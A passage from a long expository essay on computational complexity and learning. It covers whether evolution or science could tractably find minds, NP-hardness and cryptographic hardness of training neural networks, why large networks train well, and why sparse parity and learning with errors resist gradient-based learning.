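More importantly, the argument is about running a mind, and finding the right program can be much harder than running it. In Hirahara's construction, a program that contains the right keys predicts the secret bit quickly, but deciding whether a short program of this kind exists is NP-hard. Van Rooij and colleagues say their 2024 theorem would hold even if all human cognition were tractable. Whether human existence counts against their claim therefore depends on how minds come about.

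A child learns to speak and reason in a few years, starting from a genome of about 3 billion letters, which would fit into 750 megabytes. So a physical process with the right starting point can acquire human abilities from a feasible amount of experience. But children also act on the world and get help from adults, whereas Dr. Ingenia only draws recorded examples. The genome may also contain the biases that make the learning easy, in which case the hard part was finding the genome.

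Engineers could also try to work out how existing minds operate and then copy them. In *How hard is cognitive science?*, Rich, de Haan and colleagues (2021) imagine a scientist with error-free records of what a system does in various situations. The scientist wants a description of the system that fits the records and is short enough to publish. The researchers prove that finding one is intractable for some of the languages in which it might be written, even if the system is tractable. This holds even if the description has to fit only half of the data. If the scientist happens on a correct description, however, checking it is easy.

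This theorem closely resembles the one about Dr. Ingenia, and van Rooij co-wrote both papers. But the 2021 paper draws a milder conclusion, which is that cognitive science is not hopeless and that scientists should try many approaches instead of relying on one fixed procedure. Engineers who want to build human-level AI could take the same advice.

### Could evolution have done the hard part?

Several schools of psychology hold that evolution equipped people with a tractable set of mental tools. One describes the mind as a toolbox of simple rules of thumb, another says it consists entirely of specialised modules, and a third holds that people make the best use of limited time and memory. *How Intractability Spans the Cognitive and Evolutionary Levels of Explanation* (Rich, Blokpoel and colleagues, 2020) asks whether evolution could have found such designs in a feasible amount of time.

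They describe evolution as searching a class of possible minds for one whose actions score above some threshold. The input includes that class, a set of situations, the possible actions, and a score for how well each action suits each situation. They prove that this search is NP-hard for all three kinds of mind by a reduction from exact cover by 3-sets, the problem of choosing triples from a list so that every item appears exactly once. If randomness does not make NP-hard problems tractable, as is usually conjectured, then mutation and selection do not escape the result merely by being random.

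A classical optimiser, which examines every option and picks the best, is easy to evolve by the same standard, because one short program for exhaustive search works in every environment. But running that program is intractable. Rich and colleagues conclude that the three schools have moved the difficulty from the mind to evolution without removing it. They guess that evolution solved part of the problem and left minds to adjust their own strategies.

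Guerzhoy's argument in the first section starts from the existence of human minds, which some process must have produced. If producing such minds is intractable assuming P ≠ NP, then either P = NP or an exponentially unlikely event took place on Earth. Guerzhoy would sooner doubt that P ≠ NP, since at least some theorists already do.

A less drastic response is that the hardness claim does not apply to evolution on Earth. The theorem about evolution covers every possible set of situations and scores, including sets that encode exact-cover puzzles. Life on Earth supplied one particular set, which may have been easy. Rich and colleagues similarly write that the world must be somehow "friendly" to cognition, and perhaps to evolution as well. Guerzhoy's dilemma is therefore a problem only for someone who claims that producing human-level minds is intractable in the actual world, since one can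 accept that evolution succeeded and still claim that the general problem is NP-hard.

Evolution's success in producing humans is strong evidence that a mind can run on modest resources, but much weaker evidence that finding one is easy. Guerzhoy mentions a possible selection effect, since only planets where intelligence evolves have anyone to ask about it. If the chance on any suitable planet were 10⁻³⁰, a universe with 10⁴⁰ such planets would still produce intelligent species on about ten billion of them, and each species would observe that evolution had succeeded.

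### Applying the thesis to AI-by-Learning

The thesis implies that psychologists should revise an intractable model of a human capacity, but it does not directly require van Rooij and colleagues to revise AI-by-Learning, which describes what engineers are attempting rather than something people are known to do. Van Rooij and colleagues deny that anyone has succeeded at this task, so they can call it intractable without contradicting themselves.

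The idea of overgeneralisation is harder to reconcile with their conclusion. As van Rooij explains, if a general problem is tractable, so are its special cases, and if a special case is intractable, so is the general problem. Neither rule implies that a special case is intractable because the general problem is. Learning from human behaviour is a special case of learning from arbitrary samplable distributions, so the 2024 proof does not establish how hard it is. This is Guerzhoy's objection about the two meanings of D, in van Rooij's own terms.

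In the 2003 dissertation, van Rooij also answers the objection that worst-case analysis is misleading when the worst case never comes up. She argues that the worst case does occur in practice, and that if it did not, people would be solving a restricted problem with a different worst case. The same reasoning applies to AI-by-Learning, whose known hard cases are Hirahara's masked secrets. If human behaviour does not resemble them, engineers face a restricted problem whose difficulty would need separate analysis.

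Following van Rooij's method, one could list features of human behaviour that are plausibly small, such as the number of things a person can keep in mind at once, and ask whether learning is fixed-parameter tractable for any of them. A proof that it is W[1]-hard for all the plausible candidates would be much better evidence for long timelines than the 2024 theorem, though it would still be a worst-case result. A fixed-parameter algorithm with a manageable f(k) would be evidence against long timelines. Theorists have begun this kind of analysis for a narrower task, training small neural networks.

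## Training neural networks: hardness theorems and practical success

A neural network consists of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds the results and outputs a value that depends on the total. A threshold unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise. A ReLU (rectified linear unit) outputs the total if it is positive and 0 otherwise. Training means choosing weights that make the network's outputs match a set of examples.

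In 1988 Avrim Blum and Ronald Rivest proved that training is NP-hard even for a network of three units. Engineers have since trained networks with billions of weights to recognise images, translate and write programs. Theorists have also proved stronger hardness results, which rule out some of the simpler explanations for this success.

### A network of three units

Blum and Rivest's network has n inputs, each 0 or 1. The inputs feed two threshold units, called hidden units, which feed one output unit. The problem is to decide whether some choice of weights makes this network classify every example in a given list correctly.

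The proof is a reduction from set splitting, which is NP-complete. Suppose a manager wants to divide n employees between two offices so that no committee has all its members in the same office. The reduction turns this into a training set:

1. The input with no 1s has the label 1.
2. For each employee, the input with a single 1 in that employee's position has the label 0.
3. For each committee, the input with 1s in its members' positions has the label 1.

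In the case where the output is 1 only if both hidden units output 1, each employee's example must make at least one hidden unit output 0. The employees whose examples make the first unit output 0 go in the first office, and everyone else goes in the second.

No committee can have all its members in the first office. The first unit outputs 1 when every input is 0, so its cut-off is below zero. If a whole committee were in the first office, the unit would output 0 for each member alone, so each member's weight would be no higher than the cut-off. Because these weights are all negative, their total would be no higher than the cut-off either, and the unit would output 0 for the committee, contradicting the committee's label of 1. The same argument applies to the second office.

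Conversely, any valid division gives suitable weights. The first unit can assign a weight of −1 to everyone in the first office and n to everyone else, with a cut-off of −1/2. The second unit can do the same for the second office. Blum and Rivest added a few examples to rule out other kinds of output unit.

This theorem shows that for every efficient method, there is a training set on which it fails to tell whether a perfect fit exists. *The Mathematics of AI Winters* (2026) draws the modest conclusion that the existence of suitable weights is no general reason to expect a training method to find them.

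### Exact training and the number of inputs

Exact training can be even harder when outputs vary continuously. In *Training Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-complete* (2021), Abrahamsen, Kleist and Miltzow proved that exact training is complete for the class ∃ℝ, which contains NP and is probably larger. The hardest problems in ∃ℝ are equivalent to asking whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a solution in real numbers. *The Existential Theory of the Reals as a Complexity Class* (2024) states the training question as whether some weights bring the total error below a given threshold.

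The 2021 proof let an adversary choose how the units were connected. *Training Fully Connected Neural Networks is ∃ℝ-Complete* (Bertschinger, Hertrich and colleagues, 2022) showed that the result still holds for a ReLU network with two inputs and two outputs in which every unit connects to every unit in the next layer.

The step from NP to ∃ℝ matters little to engineers, because it depends on weights of unlimited precision. Computers store each weight in a fixed number of bits, so anyone can quickly check a proposed set of weights, which puts the problem back in NP.

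The two obvious parameters for a fixed-parameter analysis are the number of inputs, d, and the number of hidden units, k. If both are fixed, exhaustive search takes roughly m^(dk) steps for m examples. That is polynomial in m, but with ten inputs, four hidden units and 1,000 examples it comes to 10¹²⁰ steps. Froese and Hertrich showed in *Training Neural Networks is NP-Hard in Fixed Dimension* (2023) that if d is fixed but k can grow, the problem is NP-hard even with only two inputs. With k fixed at four ReLUs, it is W[1]-hard in d, so the exponent of m probably can't be made independent of d.

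Their paper also cites a method by Pilanci and Ergen that takes polynomial time for any fixed number of inputs to the network. The two results are compatible because Pilanci and Ergen's method may need as many hidden units as there are training examples. Requiring a small network is part of what makes the problem hard, just as the K-bit limit was in the Dr. Ingenia theorem.

Training even a single ReLU can be hard when no weights fit the data perfectly. *The Computational Complexity of Training ReLU(s)* (2018) proves that it is NP-hard to find the weights that minimise a single ReLU's squared error, even approximately. If some weights do fit the data perfectly, a linear program can find them by requiring the weighted sum to equal the label wherever the label is positive and to be at most zero wherever the label is zero.

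### Letting the learner choose the form of its answer

The theorems discussed so far concern proper learning, in which the learner must output a network of the prescribed shape. They do not show that predicting the labels by other means is hard.

Suppose the bank from the first section records 100 yes-or-no facts about each borrower, and borrowers default exactly when they meet at least one of three conditions, such as "unemployed and in debt". *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* (2025) explains why finding a rule of this form is NP-hard, using a reduction from colouring a network with three colours.

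A different form of rule is easy to find. "(A and B) or (C and D) or (E and F)" is true exactly when every requirement in a list holds, such as "A or C or E" and "A or C or F", where each requirement takes one fact from each condition. With 100 facts, there are at most 200³, or 8 million, such requirements. The bank starts with all of them and crosses out each one that some past defaulter failed to meet. It then predicts default for anyone who meets all those that remain. No genuine requirement is crossed out, so the rule fits the records, and with enough records it also predicts well. However, it may be much longer than the three conditions that generated the data.

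Blum and Rivest gave a similar example in their own paper. Training is still hard if the output unit computes whether exactly one of the two hidden units is on. But a single unit that also receives the products of pairs of inputs can compute the same function, and linear programming can find its weights. With 100 inputs, this unit has 5,051 weights.

*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) says that improper learning is not a loophole, because it "reflects what prediction actually requires". Hardness results for proper learning are therefore weak evidence about what AI developers can achieve.

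### Networks that no efficient learner can predict

Some rules are hard to learn whatever form the answer takes. Klivans and Sherstov (2006), in *Cryptographic Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, proved this for networks with two layers of threshold units, using an argument that goes back to Kearns and Valiant. It relies on public-key encryption, in which anyone can encrypt a message but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it:

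1. An eavesdropper encrypts many random bits with the public key. Each encrypted bit, paired with the original, is a training example.
2. A small network with the private key built into its weights would label every example correctly, so a suitable network exists.
3. If an efficient learner could use these examples to predict new labels noticeably better than chance, the eavesdropper could decrypt other people's messages.

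Klivans and Sherstov applied this to encryption schemes by Oded Regev, in which decryption is a very simple calculation. In one scheme, the recipient multiplies the encrypted number by a secret number and checks whether the result is close to a whole number. Regev had shown that anyone who could break this scheme could also solve every instance of a problem about finding the shortest vector in a lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions). Most cryptographers believe this lattice problem is hard.

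This theorem covers all efficient learners, but the adversary chooses both the network that produces the labels and the distribution of inputs. Later results gave the adversary less freedom. Amit Daniely and Gal Vardi (2021) proved hardness for networks whose number of hidden units grows with the number of inputs, however slowly. Chen, Gollakota, Klivans and Meka (2022) proved a cryptographic hardness result for ReLU networks with two hidden layers in which the inputs are independent Gaussian numbers, every label is correct, and the adversary chooses only the weights.

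The last of these theorems comes closest to what engineers do, but it is still a worst-case claim about the network to be learned. The hard networks have weights that conceal a cryptographic secret. By contrast, *Most Neural Networks Are Almost Learnable* (Daniely, Srebro and Vardi, 2023) gives a polynomial-time method for learning networks with random weights, at any fixed depth and to any fixed accuracy. Nobody has shown that the rules behind photographs or text resemble either kind of network.

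Proofs of improper hardness also need stronger assumptions than P ≠ NP, and these assumptions can be false. In *From average case complexity to improper learning complexity* (2013), Daniely, Linial and Shalev-Shwartz derived several hardness results from a new assumption about random logical constraints. *The Probably Approximately Correct Learning Model in Computational Learning Theory* recounts that other researchers soon refuted the assumption by finding an efficient algorithm. Theorists later proved similar results from more conservative assumptions.

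### Why P ≠ NP has not been enough

Applebaum, Barak and Xiao explained in *On Basing Lower-Bounds for Learning on Worst-Case Assumptions* (2008) why it is so difficult to derive improper hardness from NP-hardness. Suppose a reduction turned each logical formula into a program that maps a random seed r to an input x and its label y, such that a small circuit predicts the labels if and only if the formula is satisfiable.

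An improper learner may not need to find the small circuit. Given a new x, it could look for a seed that produces x and run the program from that seed to get y. This works unless the program is hard to run backwards. Functions that are easy to compute but hard to invert are called one-way functions, and most cryptography depends on them. A successful reduction would therefore have to build something like a one-way function from the worst-case hardness of satisfiability, which nobody knows how to do.

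Applebaum and colleagues proved that if the simplest kinds of reduction could show that learning is NP-hard, the polynomial hierarchy would collapse. If reductions that query the learner in a fixed number of rounds could show this, any NP problem that is hard on average would yield a one-way function, which would be a major breakthrough. They could not rule out reductions with unlimited rounds. Hirahara's theorem avoids the obstacle by limiting the length of the learner's program.

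Blanc, Koch and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs from NP-hardness*, avoided it another way, by limiting the number of examples. They attach a logical formula to each rule. Certain inputs specify the formula and a position, and the label is the bit at that position in an encoded solution to the formula. One such example reveals the formula, but a learner with few examples must solve it to predict the other bits. With enough examples, the learner has seen most of the encoded solution and can copy it.

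If NP ⊄ BPP, no polynomial-time learner can succeed on these rules with about log n examples, although about n are enough. This is the first result to use NP-hardness to show that improper learning of efficiently computable rules is hard. More data removes the need for an intractable computation here, so the result gives no reason for pessimism about developers with plenty of data.

In *ETH-Hardness of Learning Monotone Circuits and Approximating Their Size* (July 2026), Cavalar, de Rezende and colleagues considered learners that may output a circuit much larger than the one that produced the labels, as long as it uses only "and" and "or". They proved that this learning task takes more than polynomial time if a randomised version of the Exponential Time Hypothesis holds. Three months later, the original hypothesis was refuted, as Cook describes in *The Exponential Time Hypothesis is False*.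 The randomised version is also false, because a deterministic algorithm counts as a randomised one. The theorem's hardness conclusion is therefore no longer supported, and neither are the sharpest bounds by Blanc and colleagues.

### Experiments with large networks

Practitioners had long noticed that networks larger than necessary are easier to train. Livni, Shalev-Shwartz and Shamir tested this in *On the Computational Efficiency of Training Neural Networks* (2014). They generated labels with a random network and trained other networks to reproduce them, some the same size and some up to eight times as wide. The wider networks reached a low error faster.

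Fitting a three-unit network to data is NP-hard, but fitting becomes easy when a network has as many hidden units as training examples. The hidden units' weights can be random and fixed, which leaves only the output unit's weights to find. These must satisfy one linear equation per example, with as many unknowns as equations, so Gaussian elimination can solve for them. For 50,000 examples, this takes about 10¹⁴ steps, or a day and a half at a billion steps a second.

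In *Understanding Deep Learning Requires Rethinking Generalization* (2017), Chiyuan Zhang, Samy Bengio and colleagues gave a random label to each of the 50,000 small training photographs in CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten categories. A standard network with about 1.65 million weights learned all the random labels. On new photographs it was right about 10% of the time, which is chance. The same network trained on the correct labels was right about 86% of the time, even without the usual techniques for preventing overfitting. On ImageNet, with 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 categories, a larger network learned 95% of the random labels. Random labels slowed training by only a small factor.

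These experiments show that the worst-case hardness of fitting is no obstacle for networks of this size, since random labels have no pattern for training to exploit. But they also made it harder to explain why networks predict well. The formula in the first section guarantees that a rule which fits enough examples will also predict well. With 1.65 million weights of 32 bits each, there are about 2 to the power of 53 million possible networks, so the formula requires about 260 million examples to guarantee an error rate of 14%, whereas the network reached that rate with 50,000.

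### Extra weights and smooth landscapes

Engineers usually train networks by gradient descent, which repeatedly nudges each weight in the direction that reduces the error. A traditional worry was that training would get stuck in a local minimum, where no small change to the weights reduces the error even though other weights would give a lower one. Many theorists have tried to show that large networks have no such minima.

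Neural networks can represent some functions that gradient descent provably can't learn in polynomial time, such as one that checks whether an odd number of certain bits are 1. Furman, Wäldchen and colleagues (2026) point out in *Benign Loss Landscapes Can Coexist with Worst-Case Hardness* that any explanation of why training succeeds must therefore rely on a property that practical target functions have and these functions lack.

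Extra weights do not explain why networks predict well, because they help a network fit any labels, including random ones. The cryptographic theorems hold even when the learner can output a network of any polynomial size, so making the network wider does not avoid them. Language models also have too few weights to memorise their data as the CIFAR-10 network did. Meta trained its 8-billion-weight Llama 3 model of 2024 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words), or nearly 2,000 per weight.

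A loss landscape without bad local minima does not guarantee efficient learning either. Furman and colleagues studied tree tensor networks, which are simplified models whose units multiply their inputs and pass the results up a tree. These models can represent the odd-or-even function, but like ordinary networks, they cannot learn it efficiently by gradient descent. Yet the researchers proved that, for every target a model can represent, there are no bad local minima among solutions with the smallest possible weights. They checked the main proofs with Lean.

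The difficulty can instead come from saddle points, where the slope is zero but some direction still leads to lower error. For the parity function, which tells whether the number of 1s among n bits is odd or even, Furman and colleagues found a saddle point near a half-learned solution. Moving away from it reduces the error no faster than about the (n/2)th power of the distance moved, so gradient descent has almost no slope to follow when n is large. With 100 bits, a step of length 0.1 would reduce the error by at most about 10⁻⁵⁰, ignoring constants.

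### Low dimension

The manifold hypothesis, a popular explanation that refers to the data, holds that realistic inputs vary in far fewer ways than their raw size suggests. An ImageNet photograph at the usual resolution consists of 150,528 numbers, but Pope, Zhu and colleagues (2021) estimated that the photographs vary along only about 26 to 43 dimensions.

Even 26 dimensions are too many for a learner that only compares each new photograph with similar ones it has seen. A grid with just two points along each of 26 dimensions has 67 million points, about fifty times the number of training photographs in ImageNet.

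In *Hardness of Learning Neural Networks under the Manifold Hypothesis*, Kiani, Wang and Weber (2024) proved that learning remains hard even when the inputs lie on a low-dimensional surface that bends only gently. The long path round the Klee-Minty cube gives an idea of why. It is one-dimensional and could be smoothed to bend gently, but with 50 variables it passes all 2⁵⁰ corners. Inputs along such a path can be as hard to learn from as arbitrary 50-bit strings.

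Kiani and colleagues also proved that a learner can fill in the gaps between examples if the surface has a small enough volume for the data to cover it. They expect real data to fall between this case and the hard one. The smoothed-learning results described earlier rely on another kind of low dimension, in which the label depends on only a few directions in the input.

### Hierarchies and staircases

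The random hierarchy model is an artificial dataset that imitates the way images and sentences are made of parts, which have smaller parts. Suppose there are eight categories, and each can be written as a pair of symbols in eight ways. Each of those symbols can then be written as another pair in eight ways, and so on for three levels in total. This produces about 16.8 million strings of eight symbols. *How Deep Neural Networks Learn Compositional Data* (2023) estimates that a deep network needs about 8 × 8³, or roughly 4,000, examples to learn the categories. The network learns them by discovering which pairs are interchangeable, starting at the lowest level.

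That estimate came from experiments and approximate calculations. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) has since proved that deep convolutional networks can learn such data efficiently.

Daniely (2026), in *Deep Networks Learn Deep Hierarchical Models*, studied a much broader class of rules, in which each example has many labels arranged in levels that the learner does not know. First-level labels are simple functions of the input, and labels on each later level are simple functions of earlier ones. For photographs, these might be "curved line", then "wheel", then "car". Daniely proved that a standard type of network, trained one layer at a time, learns all the labels in polynomial time. Any efficient computation can appear at the top of such a hierarchy, including a cryptographic function that would probably be impossible to learn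 from its final answers alone.

This explanation passes Furman and colleagues' test because it distinguishes hard targets with helpful intermediate labels from the same targets without them. Daniely suggests that by building the internet, people unintentionally supplied labels at every level of difficulty. However, the theorem requires every example to come with all of its labels, and real examples seldom do. Daniely's suggestion is plausible, but nobody has tested whether online text contains the required hierarchy.

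A related idea is that a target can guide training by itself, without extra labels. Let each input be +1 or −1 and compare two targets:

- staircase: x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ + … + x₁x₂⋯x₁₀;
- single product: x₁x₂⋯x₁₀.

In the staircase, x₁ alone is correlated with the answer, so the network learns it first. The product x₁x₂ then adds only one variable to what the network has learned, and the network learns each later term in the same way. Training has no such starting point for the single product, because no group of fewer than ten inputs is correlated with it.

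Emmanuel Abbe and colleagues (2023) defined the leap of a target as the largest number of new variables that training must find at once. They conjectured that for d inputs and a leap of L, gradient descent takes about d^L steps, or d² if the leap is 1, and proved a version of this for certain two-layer networks. With 1,000 inputs, the staircase would take about a million steps and the product about 10³⁰. The leap is a good explanation because it separates easy targets from hard ones and quantifies the difference. But it applies to targets with a known formula and independent inputs, and nobody knows how to calculate it for a task like recognizing whether a photograph shows a car.

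### Fixed-parameter algorithms

In *Learning Deep ReLU Networks Is Fixed-Parameter Tractable* (2020), Sitan Chen, Adam Klivans and Raghu Meka took the approach that van Rooij recommended for models of the mind. Their algorithm learns ReLU networks in time that is a fixed polynomial in the number of inputs, multiplied by a function of the size, depth and weights of the network that produced the labels. This does not conflict with Froese and Hertrich's hardness results, because the algorithm assumes Gaussian inputs rather than inputs chosen by an adversary.

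Chen and colleagues' guarantee for their algorithm does not explain why training works in practice. The algorithm's running time grows exponentially with the size of the network that produced the labels, so the guarantee is useful only if that network is tiny. They also proved that gradient descent fails on some networks their algorithm can learn. This shows that a hardness theorem for gradient descent need not apply to other methods, but practitioners succeed with gradient descent itself.

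### What theory cannot yet explain

*There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) is optimistic, but it describes current understanding as "primitive" and says that theory plays little role in everyday practice. No theorem starts from a measured property of ordinary text and concludes that standard training will produce a model as capable as existing ones. The results on hierarchies and staircases come closest, but they cover invented data or simplified training methods.

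Worst-case theory also continues to produce limits that do not seem to constrain language models. Arenas, Barceló and colleagues (2026), in *Language Generation in the Limit*, considered a learner that sees strings from one of several known artificial languages and must produce new strings from the same language. For regular languages, the simplest standard type, the number of examples needed to guarantee success can be doubly exponential in the number of candidate languages. For context-free languages, which allow nested phrases, no program can calculate how many examples are enough, even when there are only two candidates.

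In the proofs, the learner sees only strings that several candidate languages share, so even a huge number of examples does not let it tell the candidates apart. People do not write to conceal which language they are using, so the theorem's conclusion cannot be applied directly to language models. This difference is still far from explaining why those models learn as much as they do.

Engineers therefore can't yet tell from theory whether a new task is closer to recognising photographs or to breaking a cipher. As with satisfiability solvers, they mostly have to find out by trying.

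## Parity and encryption: functions that are hard to learn on average

Theory gives reliable warnings about tasks that resemble breaking a cipher. Theorists can describe simple functions that ordinary neural network training should fail to learn, and in experiments training fails about when they expect. Unlike Blum and Rivest's theorem, these predictions are a useful guide because they concern typical instances drawn from a stated distribution.

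### Levin's definition and Impagliazzo's worlds

Leonid Levin founded the theory of average-case complexity in the 1980s by studying pairs, each made up of a problem and a distribution over its instances. Even defining "fast on average" takes some care. Suppose a method needs n steps on most inputs but 2ⁿ steps on one input in every 2ⁿ. Its average running time is about n + 1. On a computer that squares every running time, the rare inputs take 2²ⁿ steps and the average jumps to more than 2ⁿ, although a polynomial slowdown shouldn't turn an easy problem into a hard one. Levin therefore averaged a small power of the running time T. A method is fast on average if, for some ε > 0,

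E[T^ε] grows at most in proportion to n.

With ε = 1/2, the method in the example passes on the slower computer too.

Cryptography needs more than problems that are hard on average. Someone who sets a hard puzzle as a lock must also know the solution, so there has to be a quick way to generate hard instances together with their answers. One-way functions, which are easy to compute but hard to invert, provide this. Formally, for such a function f, every efficient method A has only a negligible chance of finding an input that gives a known output:

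Pr[f(A(f(x))) = f(x)] is negligible when x is random.

Multiplying two large primes is the usual candidate, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product. But benwr (2026) points out in *Some background on the possibility of an impending cryptographic disaster* that basically no problems have been proved to be hard in this way.

In 1995 Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds compatible with what theorists knew. Quanta Magazine's *Which Computational Universe Do We Live In?* (2022) introduces them for general readers.

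| World | What is true in it |
|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P = NP, or something nearly as useful, so even the worst instances are easy |
| Heuristica | Some NP problems are hard in the worst case, but typical instances are always easy |
| Pessiland | Some NP problems are hard on typical instances, but there are no one-way functions |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption does not |
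| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists |

*Learning, Compression, and Meta-Complexity* (Goldberg, Nanashima and Oliveira, 2026) confirms that nobody yet knows which of these worlds we live in. In Heuristica, every NP-hardness proof would be correct, but people would hardly ever meet a hard instance. Even someone who wrote a program to generate hard instances would mostly get easy ones.

The boundary between Pessiland and Minicrypt is the important one for learning. *Learning with distributional inverters* (Binnendyk, Carmosino and colleagues, 2021) recounts a theorem that Impagliazzo and Levin proved in 1990. Suppose that an efficient process generates a sequence and a learner has to predict the next element. This is always possible, in an average-case sense, if and only if there are no one-way functions. Most cryptographers believe that one-way functions exist, which would make some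 efficient processes unpredictable, but the theorem gives no reason to think that human behaviour is one of them.

Binnendyk and colleagues also used the idea of running a sampling program backwards, mentioned above with Applebaum and colleagues' result. They studied learners that can request labels for inputs of their choice, and showed that, for a broad class of rules, learning over a samplable distribution is harder than learning over uniformly random inputs only if the program that generates the distribution is hard to run backwards.

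### Looking for a hidden subset

In the k-sparse parity problem, each input consists of n bits, each +1 or −1 with equal probability. The label y is the product of k of those bits, so it is −1 if an odd number of the k bits are −1, and +1 otherwise. The learner must work out from labeled examples which k bits determine the label.

With n = 100, there are 161,700 possible subsets for k = 3 and about 5 × 10²⁰ for k = 20. Very little data is enough to identify the right one. A wrong subset agrees with each label only half the time, so with k = 20 the chance that any wrong subset fits 79 random examples is below one in a thousand. But trying every subset, at a billion a second, takes less than a millisecond for k = 3 and about 17,000 years for k = 20.

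The search is so hard because finding only some of the bits does not improve the learner's predictions. A learner that has found 19 of the 20 bits and multiplies them together predicts the label correctly exactly half the time, no better than guessing. With photographs, partial progress does help, since a network that can detect wheels can already recognise cars better than chance.

Gradient descent depends on that sort of partial credit. If training minimises the squared error, the slope for a given weight is the average of (output − y) × g(x), where g(x) measures how fast the output changes with that weight. Only the part E[y g(x)] depends on the hidden subset. Any two different parities are uncorrelated, and for this reason

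the sum of E[y_S g(x)]² over all N subsets S ≤ E[g(x)²],

where y_S is the label that subset S would give. If g has a typical size of 1, the average squared signal is therefore at most 1/N, and the signal itself is typically no larger than 1/√N. That is about 1/400 for k = 3 and 4 × 10⁻¹¹ for k = 20. Random variation in an average over m examples is about 1/√m, so the learner needs roughly N examples before it can distinguish the signal from chance.

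Michael Kearns's statistical query model extends this argument to many methods besides gradient descent. Here the learner never sees individual examples. It asks for averages over the whole distribution, such as how often the first two bits agree with the label, and receives answers that are accurate to within a tolerance τ. To learn k-sparse parity, such a learner needs at least about

Nτ² queries.

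In the proof, every query gets the answer that would be correct if the labels were coin tosses. By the inequality above, this answer is within τ of the truth for all but at most 1/τ² subsets. Each query therefore eliminates at most 1/τ² candidates, and there are N to eliminate. Estimating an average to within τ takes about 1/τ² examples, so the number of queries times the number of examples per query is at least about N, whatever the tolerance.

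This bound does not depend on P ≠ NP or any other unproved assumption, and it holds for typical subsets, not just a few unusually hard ones. However, it covers only methods that work from averages.

### What networks do on parity

Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Ohad Shamir and Shaked Shammah tested this in 2017. In their version, the hidden subset could be any size, so there were 2ⁿ candidates. They trained networks with one hidden layer of 10n ReLUs, which is large enough to represent any parity of n bits. Training slowed down as n increased, and with 30 bits the network still did no better than chance after a reasonable training time, even though suitable weights existed. There are about a billion subsets of 30 bits, so the typical signal is about 1/33,000 the size of the slope.

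Boaz Barak and colleagues (2022) tested small values of k, for which the theory does not rule out success. They trained several kinds of network, including transformers, the design behind today's language models, on problems such as finding the 3 relevant bits out of 50. The networks succeeded, and the number of training steps they needed grew roughly like n raised to a multiple of k, close to the statistical-query bound.

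Accuracy in these experiments stayed near 50% for a long time and then rose abruptly to 100%. Barak and colleagues showed that the network was making steady progress throughout, rather than searching at random, because the weights on the right bits grew slightly faster than the others. Neither the error rate nor the loss revealed this progress, so a flat curve is poor evidence that a network will never learn a task. The steep dependence on k remains, however. With 100 bits, going from k = 3 to k = 4 multiplies the number of subsets by about 24.

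At least one form of neural network training can learn large parities. Emmanuel Abbe and Colin Sandon proved in 2020 that gradient descent on one example at a time, with a specially designed network and enough numerical precision, can imitate any efficient learning method. But nobody trains networks that way, and ordinary training behaves much as the statistical-query bound predicts.

### Three ways to make parity easy

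The simplest way is to switch to Gaussian elimination. It solves noiseless parity, which is a system of linear equations over GF(2), just as it solved XOR-SAT and Hirahara's masked secrets. With 100 bits, a little over 100 examples and about a million steps are enough, even for k = 20. An AI agent that recognised the problem could write the program itself.

Another way is to choose the inputs. A learner who can ask for labels needs only 101, one for any starting input and one for each of the 100 inputs that differ from it in a single bit. The label changes exactly when the flipped bit belongs to the subset. Scientists do much the same when they vary one factor at a time, but Dr. Ingenia cannot do this because the doctor only collects records.

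The remaining way is to show the learner intermediate steps, and it matters most for language models. Suppose each example with k = 20 includes running products of the hidden bits, starting with two bits and adding one at a time until the product is the full label. The learner first chooses among 4,950 pairs, then finds each new bit from at most 98 candidates. In total it considers about 6,600 possibilities instead of 5 × 10²⁰.

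Noam Wies, Yoav Levine and Amnon Shashua proved in 2023 that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, can learn parity efficiently from examples with intermediate results, even where learning from the final labels alone is infeasible. Juno Kim and Taiji Suzuki extended this to a one-layer transformer. If training supplies the correct earlier steps each time the model predicts the next, a single gradient update is enough. If the model must generate the whole chain itself, it can still learn efficiently, provided it uses extra data to check its intermediate steps.

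Nirmit Joshi and colleagues (2025) looked beyond parity to answers produced by applying the same next-word rule many times, which is how a language model writes out its reasoning. They found a class of rules that can carry out any efficient computation and can be learned efficiently from complete records of the reasoning. The number of records needed doesn't grow with the length of the reasoning. When the learner sees only questions and final answers, the same kind of problem can be intractable under cryptographic assumptions.

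So a function may be easy to learn from worked examples even if it is hopeless to learn from final answers. A hardness theorem about learning from labels alone therefore has little bearing on a system trained on textbooks, proofs and computer code, which are full of intermediate steps. Daniely's hierarchies of labels led to a similar conclusion, and again it is hard to know how much of human skill people have written down in enough detail. With ciphers, people avoid publishing the intermediate steps of a decryption because those steps would reveal the key.

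### Noisy labels

Gaussian elimination stops working when some of the labels are wrong, because it adds equations together and their errors accumulate. If each label is wrong 10% of the time, the sum of 20 labels is right only 50.6% of the time. This version of the problem is called learning parity with noise.

A learner could instead pick 100 examples, hope that they are all correct, solve them and test the result on fresh data. With 100 bits, this works about once in 38,000 attempts, so it takes under a minute at a billion steps a second. With 1,000 bits, the chance per attempt falls to about 2 × 10⁻⁴⁶. A cleverer method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2000, takes about 2^(n/log n) steps for n bits, ignoring constants, or about 2¹⁰⁰ steps for 1,000 bits.

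Learning with errors, which Oded Regev introduced in 2005, uses larger numbers than bits. There is a secret list s of n numbers between 0 and q − 1. Each example consists of a random list a of the same length and the label

b = a₁s₁ + a₂s₂ + … + aₙsₙ + e (mod q),

where e is a small random error and "mod q" means keeping only the remainder after division by q. Take q = 101 and the secret (5, 17, 80). For a = (2, 10, 1), the sum is 260, which leaves a remainder of 58, and an error of 1 makes the label 59. With three numbers the secret is easy to find, but cryptographers use hundreds.

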